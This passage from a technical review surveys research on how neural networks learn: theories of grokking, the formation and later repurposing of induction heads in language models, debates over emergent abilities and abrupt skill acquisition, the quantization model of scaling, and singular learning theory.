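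The main problem for the theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. However, the networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or with dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training. Varma and colleagues respond that gradient descent is probably biased towards efficient circuits even without weight decay, but less strongly. That could explain why grokking tends to be slower without weight decay, but they did not test this idea.

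In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the size of the initial weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training data in many ways, most of which generalise badly. In their account, networks generalise best when the overall size of their weights, w, is near some value w_c. A network that starts at a larger size w₀ quickly fits the training data, but generalises only once weight decay has shrunk its weights to about w_c. With weight decay of strength γ, the size falls as w₀e^(−γt), so this takes a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Halving γ should therefore double the delay. In a toy experiment, the time to generalise did vary with γ in this way, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on γ.

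Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on ordinary data. When they cut the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits from 60,000 training images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training images. They also produced grokking with molecules and, more weakly, with film reviews. On arithmetic, they almost eliminated grokking by holding the weights at a small overall size. But arithmetic networks grok even when their weights start at the standard size, so large starting weights can't fully explain it. *Omnigrok* attributes this to the networks' weights growing while they memorise. Arithmetic accuracy also depends far more on good internal representations. A digit classifier with mediocre ones still gets about 95% right, whereas an addition network does no better than guessing.

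In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample to accounts of grokking that require shrinking weights. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked even though the overall size of its weights increased. They propose that the network fits its training data while training is lazy, and generalises later, when training becomes rich and the network learns new features.

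To test this, they multiplied a network's output by a factor α. A large α makes training lazy, as large starting weights do. Lowering α shortened the delay and eventually removed it, both in a network trained on handwritten digits and in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In the digit experiment, the starting weights were the same size for every α. This suggests that large starting weights cause grokking only because they make training lazy.

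These explanations are at least partly compatible. The efficiency theory explains why a general circuit eventually displaces a memorising one, but Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit develops more slowly. Lazy training is one possible reason. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two ideas in a formal analysis, in which a fast phase leads to the lazy solution and a slow second phase leads to the rich one. Weight decay can start or speed up the second phase.

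*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the slow phase with a model that has only three weights. The model multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its single training example has the inputs 1, 1 and 1 and the target 3, so any three weights that sum to 3 fit it perfectly. The weights 2, 1 and 0 fit, for instance, but they give 4 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, whose sum is 6. Training with weight decay quickly reaches weights that fit, then slowly moves them towards the smallest ones that do. These are 1, 1 and 1, which add any three numbers correctly. The model learns to add because the smallest solution happens to be the general one, which need not be true of other tasks.

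*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts that the delay before generalisation grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the size of the weights after memorising and their size after generalising, much as in the formula from *Omnigrok*. All 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked, with delays about 3.5 times as long as for addition, in line with their larger weights after memorising. But as Power and colleagues had pointed out, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is addition with the symbols renamed, so this result is little evidence about other kinds of task. A more informative test used sparse parity, where the network has to determine whether the number of ones among a few relevant inputs is odd or even. The theory predicted grokking only if memorising took much larger weights than generalising. Memorising did not take much larger weights on this task, and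 test accuracy rose together with training accuracy.

Researchers still disagree about how much the size of the weights itself matters. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that weight decay acts as a threshold for forming periodic structure in two-layer networks. This is hard to reconcile with the network that grokked without weight decay, unless other details of training matter. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and late generalisation as unclear. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which cannot build new features, so the move from lazy to rich training can't explain every case.

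Researchers can often shorten the delay, whatever causes it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes how Lee and colleagues sped up grokking more than 50-fold by amplifying the parts of the gradient that change slowly from one step to the next. This suggests that training pushes steadily but weakly towards the general solution, which fits the finding that the circuit grows gradually. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) cites work by Yıldırım, who sped up grokking by keeping a transformer's activations on the surface of a sphere, so that the model could not change its answers simply by making the activations larger.

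### Does grokking happen in language models?

Language models may not grok in the way these small networks do. Grokking requires a network to fit a limited set of examples long before it generalises, but pretraining usually shows a model each text about once. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new examples at every step, training loss and test loss fell together. When they gave it only 700 examples, it grokked. Varma and colleagues argue that sharp transitions depend on a gap between inefficient circuits that are learned quickly and efficient ones that are learned slowly, but they expect realistic models to have many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies.

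In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless claim to have found grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the many feed-forward blocks, or experts, in a layer. They examined ten checkpoints and counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. They then lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code and other subjects.

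They paired groups of training texts with similar test questions and found "local" grokking, where accuracy on the questions jumped some time after loss on the texts had levelled off. They did not find a single moment when the whole model stopped memorising and began to generalise. After the loss had levelled off, different texts also came to take more similar routes through the experts, which suggests that the model was still reorganising its computation.

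The evidence for grokking itself is weak. A model trained on each text about once can have a low loss on a text before training on it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so their measure of memorisation may partly measure generalisation. They also grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct, which partly creates any sharp jump within a group. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the improvements come from pretraining alone.

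Muckatira and colleagues tried to build a closer equivalent of the original experiments. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They took the contrasting phrases from each pair, such as *Paula references* and *Paula reference*, and checked whether either appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical phenomena, the 60-million-parameter models took 100 to 900 steps longer to reach 80% accuracy on pairs whose phrases were absent from the training text than on the other pairs. Splitting the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce this lag.

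The lag seems real, but it may not reflect a move from memorising to generalising. Phrases that appear in web text probably contain more common words, which language models learn first, and the random groups do not control for this. The researchers also counted a phrase as having appeared if it occurred at any time in the 2,000 steps, even after the checkpoint they were testing. The five phenomena are what remained of BLiMP's 67 datasets after a selection that excluded, among others, those that the models learned too early or too late. Muckatira and colleagues stress that the training data may have contained other sentences that follow the same grammatical rules.

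Neither study shows a language model fitting a fixed set of examples and generalising from it long afterwards. The results from arithmetic may apply better to small datasets that a model sees many times, but even then more training does not guarantee a general solution. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with 10.6 million parameters that trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million iterations. It solved about 98% of problems of familiar kinds but none of the 40 held-out combinations.

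## How do induction heads form in language models?

Induction heads form in the ordinary pretraining of language models, whereas grokking has so far been clear only in small networks trained on limited data. An induction head predicts that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the same text, while a bigram subnetwork predicts what usually follows that token in the training data. Researchers have tracked how induction heads form in models ranging from two-layer networks to ones with 13 billion parameters, and they have had to revise some early conclusions about what the heads do.

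### Two heads that work together

Take the text A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The pattern suggests that C comes next. To predict this, the model has to get from the final B to the earlier C, but the activations for C at first contain nothing about the B before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing link. At each position, it attends to the token just before and adds information about that token:

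| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "comes after A" |
| 3 | C | "comes after B" |
| 4 | A | "comes after C" |
| 5 | B | "comes after A" |

The induction head is in a later layer than the previous-token head. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position, compares it with a key from each earlier position, and attends most to the positions whose keys match. At position 5, the induction head's query represents B. Its keys are computed from what the previous-token head added, so the query matches the key at position 3, which represents "comes after B". The induction head copies the token at that position, C, making C more likely as the next token.

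The rule works for any tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. Heads can pass this test in more than one way. GPT-2 seems to have a variant in which the earlier head finds the position of the previous B, and the induction head then moves one place forward.

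### A sudden improvement early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run each. The smallest had a single layer and no feed-forward layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model benefits from earlier text, they defined the in-context learning score:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

They averaged the score, the loss at position 500 minus the loss at position 50, over many texts. It is negative when a model predicts later tokens better. In every model with more than one layer, the size of this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then hardly changed. (For the small models, they also give a window of 1 to 3 billion tokens.) A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about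 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Induction heads and a small bump in the loss curve both appeared in the same window. The bump was the only place where the curve did not flatten out steadily. The model's predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book changed as they would if it were copying from earlier in the text. It became better at completing the name *Dursleys*, which appears several times, and worse at predicting the first *Mrs Potter*, because *Dursley* had followed *Mrs* until then.

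The one-layer models went through none of this, as expected if the improvement depends on induction heads, which need two layers. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in other ways too. To isolate the cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key contained some of the key from the position before:

new key at position j = σ(α) · (key at j) + (1 − σ(α)) · (key at j − 1)

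Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. With this "smeared key", the key for C in the example contains part of the key for B, so a single head can do what otherwise takes two. The one-layer model then showed the sudden improvement, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than before. They tested the change only at these two sizes.

The smeared-key experiment and the ablations both provide causal evidence. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score. In small models with feed-forward layers, ablation showed that the heads matter, but the evidence that they account for most in-context learning is weaker, because attention and feed-forward layers may produce it together.

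For the larger models, the evidence is mainly correlational. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them and only about 15 checkpoints per run, so two changes falling in the same interval is weaker evidence that they are related. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that also matched words across languages or followed abstract patterns, so these heads can do more than literal copying. But when induction heads form, the model might be learning to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results.

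### What the training data must be like

Language models learn from examples in their input without being designed to, so something about ordinary text must encourage it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the relevant properties by training networks on images of handwritten characters, whose statistics they could control. Each training sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth that the network had to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels in its weights or find a matching character in the sequence and copy its label.

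The test used new characters with random labels, so only the second strategy, learning from context, could solve it. Networks learned this strategy when the data was bursty and had many classes, each of them rare. In bursty data, a character tends to appear several times in one sequence, as a surname does in a news story. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved learning from context and weakened memorisation. Learning from context also improved when each character had several possible labels, with only one used within a sequence, and when the images of each character varied more.

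In these experiments, a network usually learned either to memorise classes or to use the context. It learned to do both when a few classes were very common and most were rare, with frequencies falling off about as steeply as those of words in many languages. It then memorised the common classes and used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn from context on the same data, so the architecture also mattered.

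Text differs from labelled images. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested more directly what induction heads need. They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real web text and varied the frequency and reliability of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

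Whether induction heads formed depended more on how reliably a repeated token had the same successor as before than on how often tokens repeated. Two-layer models formed induction heads when 10% of tokens were repeats and 90% of these had the same successor. They did not when 90% were repeats and only 10% had the same successor, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. With repeats at 10%, induction heads formed at a reliability of 30% but not at 20%. When each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, no induction heads formed even at the highest levels of repetition, at least by the usual attention-based measure. Skewed word frequencies and groups of similar words made a difference only in borderline cases. The conditions that Chan and colleagues identified may therefore help mainly when useful repetition is scarce.

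### Gradual parts can produce a sharp change

The improvement can be sudden even if every part of the circuit forms gradually. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers to label characters using two labelled examples in the context. For a long time, the network only picked one of the two labels it had seen, so its accuracy stayed near 50%. Accuracy then rose to almost 100%.

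To find out what produced the jump, they held parts of the circuit fixed during training, as if those parts already worked perfectly, and watched the others learn. They found three parts:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward,
- matching the current token against this information,
- copying the label that the match points to into the output.

When any two were fixed, the loss for the third fell smoothly, but when all three had to learn together, the loss plateaued and then dropped sharply.

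The reason resembles the one in the two-layer linear network, where each weight's gradient depends on the weight in the other layer. If a circuit's output is the product of three strengths, and each has reached a tenth of its final value, the output is a thousandth of its final value. Changing any one of them then has little effect on the loss, so all three improve slowly. When each reaches half its final value, the output is an eighth of its final value. Singh and colleagues show this pattern in a toy model of three multiplied vectors.

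The contributions of different induction heads, by contrast, roughly add up. The second layer had eight heads, and accuracy was around 98% whether researchers kept only the strongest head or removed only that one. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time would therefore have concluded that most of them did nothing. Any one of them could learn the task alone, but more slowly.

The three parts also explain why some data delay the transition. More kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, and more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the order in which the same three parts form in a simplified transformer whose weights start at zero. The context has N labeled items, and the network has to give the label of one of them.

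At first, attention is spread evenly, so the heads return an average of the whole context. The right label makes up a share of about 1/N of this average, which is enough for the output weights to start copying. Matching comes second. It needs information about the preceding item, but the untrained first layer supplies only a faint version, and the gradient for matching is proportional to 1/N². Once copying and matching are in place, attention to the previous token develops quickly. The parts thus form in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. The proof assumes that only these three parts can learn, though simulations with the other weights free to change looked much the same. (Whether other mechanisms form in sudden steps is the subject of the next section.)

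### Learning from context can fade

Chan and colleagues trained their networks for 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the same setting in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* but trained for up to 50 million steps. The ability to use labels from the context appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. The network gradually came to rely on labels memorised in its weights instead. The ability disappeared at every model depth they tried. Using more classes or moderately skewed class frequencies only slowed its decline.

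In a sense, this is grokking in reverse, since memorised answers replace a general method. As with grokking, penalising large weights favoured the general method, and a suitable penalty seemed to prevent the fading altogether.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models. The networks saw about 32,000 images, each with a fixed label, and could eventually memorise all of them. New names and phrases keep appearing in text, and a model can't memorise them all, so induction should remain useful. In the Pythia models, accuracy at learning from examples in the prompt kept rising until the end of training. But the experiment does show that a model can lose an ability it has acquired even while its loss is falling.

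### Heads that change their function

That measurement comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). "In-context learning" often means few-shot learning, where a model works out a task, such as translating words, from a few examples in the prompt. Many researchers had credited induction heads with this ability too. Yin and Steinhardt challenged that claim by comparing induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task itself.

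To find function vector heads, researchers gave a model ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Removing induction heads also reduced it, but some heads score highly on both the induction and function vector measures. When they left the function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

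This is consistent with the earlier result about the in-context learning score, which instead measures the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that score more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads help a model predict later tokens, but they explain little of how a large model picks up a task from examples.

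The two kinds of head are nevertheless related. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function vector heads into induction heads.

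Two conjectures could explain why some induction heads turn into function vector heads during training, but not the reverse. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, which a head abandons once it has learned the more effective function vector mechanism. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that a function vector head combines induction with another mechanism, and its induction score falls only because it now splits its attention between the two. In that case, heads without any induction behaviour should matter less, but removing them still hurt few-shot accuracy. A more direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

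Induction heads also replace one another during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) scored every head at each of ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Induction appeared early in all three models, by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo 1B. Most of the heads responsible for it at the end of training had appeared by then, but so had others that later lost the ability, including some of the strongest. Some of these may have turned into function vector heads, a change that Yin and Steinhardt observed and that also causes a head to lose its induction score.

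### Predicting when the heads form

The timing of induction heads turns out to be fairly predictable. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and context lengths, added the Pythia models, and fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction begins to rise:

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the sequence length reduces this to about 1,800 updates but raises the token count to 60 million, because each update contains twice as much text. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

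The formula is less reliable for training runs very different from those used to fit it. The small models of Olsson and colleagues were trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, with about a million tokens per update. The formula predicts that their induction heads would start forming at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported window of 1 to 3 billion. Their sequences were longer than any in the fit, and the learning rate increased until 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads' formation.

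The formula and the theory of Muşat and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The theory predicts that the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. In the theory's task, a longer context adds only distractors, and the network still makes one prediction per sequence. In real text, a longer context also brings more predictions per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues argue that these benefits outweighed the difficulty of searching a longer context in their experiments.

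The transition does not seem to depend on particular texts, either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run. Influential samples from any stage of training helped the heads form when the researchers inserted them into the 100 steps in which the heads emerged. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in those steps. These results are consistent with a circuit that develops gradually from ordinary repetition throughout the training data until its effects become visible.

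Predicting which heads will form the induction circuit is harder. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, any two of the heads could form it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) varied the initial weights of such a model to see which pair would do so. It was not always the pair with the largest initial weights.

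## Do mechanisms form in sudden steps?

Induction heads appear within a short window, although the parts of their circuit form gradually. The addition circuit in small networks grows for thousands of epochs before test scores jump. So a mechanism can form gradually even when behaviour changes suddenly. Conversely, a language model's average loss falls smoothly during most of training, but this curve could be the sum of many abrupt changes, each affecting only a small part of the text. Researchers still disagree about how much of learning is abrupt once they account for both effects.

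### All-or-nothing scoring

The dispute began over model size rather than training time. In 2022, researchers reported "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, that seemed absent in small language models and present in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

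Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is p^10:

| p | Average wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes an average of two wrong tokens per answer, but the score stays near zero. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 removes about as many and raises the score by 80 percentage points. Small test sets make the improvement look even more sudden. On 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually get none right and appear unable to do the task.

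Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by how many changes each answer needed to become correct, the improvement was smooth. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

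This is a good reason not to treat a jump in accuracy as evidence of a new mechanism. It is weaker evidence about how mechanisms form, because the average error per token could change smoothly even if particular skills changed abruptly.

### Jumps that remain under other scores

Some thresholds persist when researchers use continuous scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared their pretraining loss with their test scores at many checkpoints. On the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval, models of all three sizes scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The probability they gave to the correct option, which is a continuous score, also showed a threshold.

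The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options, started to improve earlier. Du and colleagues point out that this can happen without a model getting better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that confidently picks one at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% has a lower, and so better, score of 0.75, even though neither has any information about the right answer. Still, Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a jump, since performance climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2.

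The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols among the tasks where jumps remain. It also argues that the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used can miss jumps. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four model sizes would not have counted as emergent. But with only four sizes, scores might have risen gradually from 20% to 90% at the sizes in between.

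Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits neither side of the dispute. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. Above a minimum size, the runs split into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trains only one model of each size will see a jump in performance when a run happens to land in the successful cluster, even though the probability of success has barely changed.

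The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also appeared in a language model. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. The groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a fairly modest skill.

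These comparisons between finished models do not show how a mechanism forms during a training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped together in small transformers. One badly chosen score is less likely to explain a jump across several measures, but the result does not identify a mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump persists across different scores, prompts and data subsets, and whether a mechanism explains it. Induction heads come closer to meeting these criteria than most examples, because the improvement appears in the loss itself and researchers have changed its timing by changing the architecture.

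### A smooth curve made of many steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that smooth improvement is the sum of many sudden steps. Their model makes three assumptions:

- What a network learns consists of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it.
- Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
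- The usefulness of the quanta follows a power law. The share of predictions that need the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

In the simplest version, each prediction needs one quantum, and lacking it always adds the same amount to the loss. The avoidable loss of a network with the first n quanta is then proportional to the share of predictions that need one of the others:

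L(n) − L(∞) ∝ Σ k^−(α+1), summed over k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α

If α is 1, the first 10 quanta cover 94.2% of predictions and the first 100 cover 99.4%. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore reduces the avoidable loss about tenfold. Each later quantum lowers the average loss too little for the drop to be visible on the curve.

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the avoidable loss also falls as N^−α in a model with N weights. If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)) over S training steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory can be accurate for model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

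Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 tasks to show that sudden drops in the loss on individual tasks can add up to a smooth overall curve. Each task was a version of sparse parity, the odd-or-even task from the research on grokking, and some were far more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly.

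The evidence from language is much less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that these tokens need several quanta. But one can split any gradual curve into small steps by assuming enough quanta, so gradual improvement on a token can't count against the theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* adds that researchers have to look for the quanta after training, that the ones they find often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats quanta as independent of each other.

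*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) drops the assumption that skills are independent. In its model, the next skill a network learns is the available one with the highest p/κ, where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network has already learned. For example, computing x⁸ directly may be hard to learn, but a network that can already square numbers only needs to square three times in a row.

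They first trained a network on 64 separate odd-or-even tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on a typical task. They then combined pairs of these tasks, so that the answer was 0 only if both parts were 1. On one such task, the loss followed the staircase that the theory predicts. Before the network has learned either part, the lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits. Once it has learned one part, the answer is certain half the time and equally likely to be 0 or 1 the other half, so the lowest possible loss is 0.5 bits. The loss levelled off near this value, then fell again when the network learned the second part.

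The order of learning depended on the data. The networks learned the simpler components first when combined tasks were about as common as their components, but when combined tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them before the components, apparently by a more direct route. So even if networks learn skills in separate steps, the logic of the task does not determine their order. All these datasets were designed as sets of separate tasks, unlike ordinary text.

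### Looking for hidden breakthroughs

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method for finding abrupt changes without deciding in advance which skills to look for. POLCA tracks each token's loss separately, because an average over all tokens can hide a change that affects only a few. It also divides each token's loss among directions in the space of weights, because one token may benefit from several skills learned at different times.

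Between two checkpoints, the change in a token's loss that POLCA assigns to a direction b is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved 0.1 along b, then b gets credit for lowering the loss by 0.2. Adding up these amounts over training gives one curve for each token and direction. An algorithm then groups tokens whose curves along the same direction have similar shapes, on the assumption that such tokens rely on the same skill. For the directions, the researchers use those in which the loss curves most strongly at successive checkpoints, and they discard any along which the average loss rises over training.

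The main test was a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer has a distinctive loss curve, so grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves was enough to separate the digits. This grouping did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. In its best group for carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in a group found by POLCA.

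The average loss levelled off around step 1,000. In 35.5% of the groups that POLCA found, the typical breakthrough came later, but ordinary loss curves revealed no such groups. These late breakthroughs are not necessarily abrupt, because the study defines a breakthrough as the point where a curve's slope changes most in a certain direction, and even a very gradual curve has such a point. The share of groups with late breakthroughs also depended on which directions POLCA used. With random directions, it fell to 3%, although the researchers could still find a group with 90% carries.

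Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the model had to predict *to* or *from* after the first clause of a sentence. In several groups, the curve for one direction changed suddenly while the tokens' total loss fell smoothly. However, the descriptions were produced partly by hand, and unlike in the carrying experiment, there were no known correct answers to check them against. Applying POLCA to a much larger model would take a lot of computing resources, because the method needs frequent checkpoints and repeated calculations of curvature.

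### How many weights do equally well?

Singular learning theory is a possible explanation for why learning might have distinct stages. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights produce the same function. For example, if a unit multiplies its input by a and then by b, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. If b is 0, a can have any value without affecting the output. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models with this kind of redundancy. Developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how structure forms in networks, applies it to training.

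The theory measures redundancy by volume. Suppose that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is higher by at most ε. As ε gets small, this volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give two examples with two weights each:

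- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the minimum is at the bottom of a round bowl. The volume is proportional to ε, so λ is 1.
- If the loss is w₁²·w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and very flat near those lines. The volume is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

Making ε 16 times smaller shrinks the volume 16-fold in the first example but only halves it in the second. The lower the LLC, the more ways there are to change the weights without harming the model. In an ordinary bowl with d weights, λ is d/2, so we can think of the LLC roughly as half the number of weights that matter. The LLC is also about how many more bits we need to specify the weights each time we halve the allowed error.

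This matters for learning because of a result about Bayesian inference, which does not choose a single set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability and updates the probabilities as it sees more examples. A region of similar weights becomes probable if its weights fit the data well or if a large volume of them fit reasonably well. The free energy F combines these two considerations, and the region with the lowest F has the most probability. After n examples,

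F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the region's best point and log is the natural logarithm. The first term grows faster than the second, so fit matters more and more as examples accumulate.

For example, compare a simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 2 with a complex one that has a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 20:

| Examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
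|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 188.2 |
| 2,866 | 302.5 | 302.5 |
| 5,000 | 517.0 | 420.3 |

The complex solution becomes more probable than the simple one near n = 2,900. The switch is abrupt even though F changes smoothly with n for both solutions, because a region's probability is proportional to e^(−F), if we ignore smaller terms. Between a hundred examples before the crossover and a hundred examples after it, the odds go from about 80 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to about 80 to 1 in favor of the complex one.

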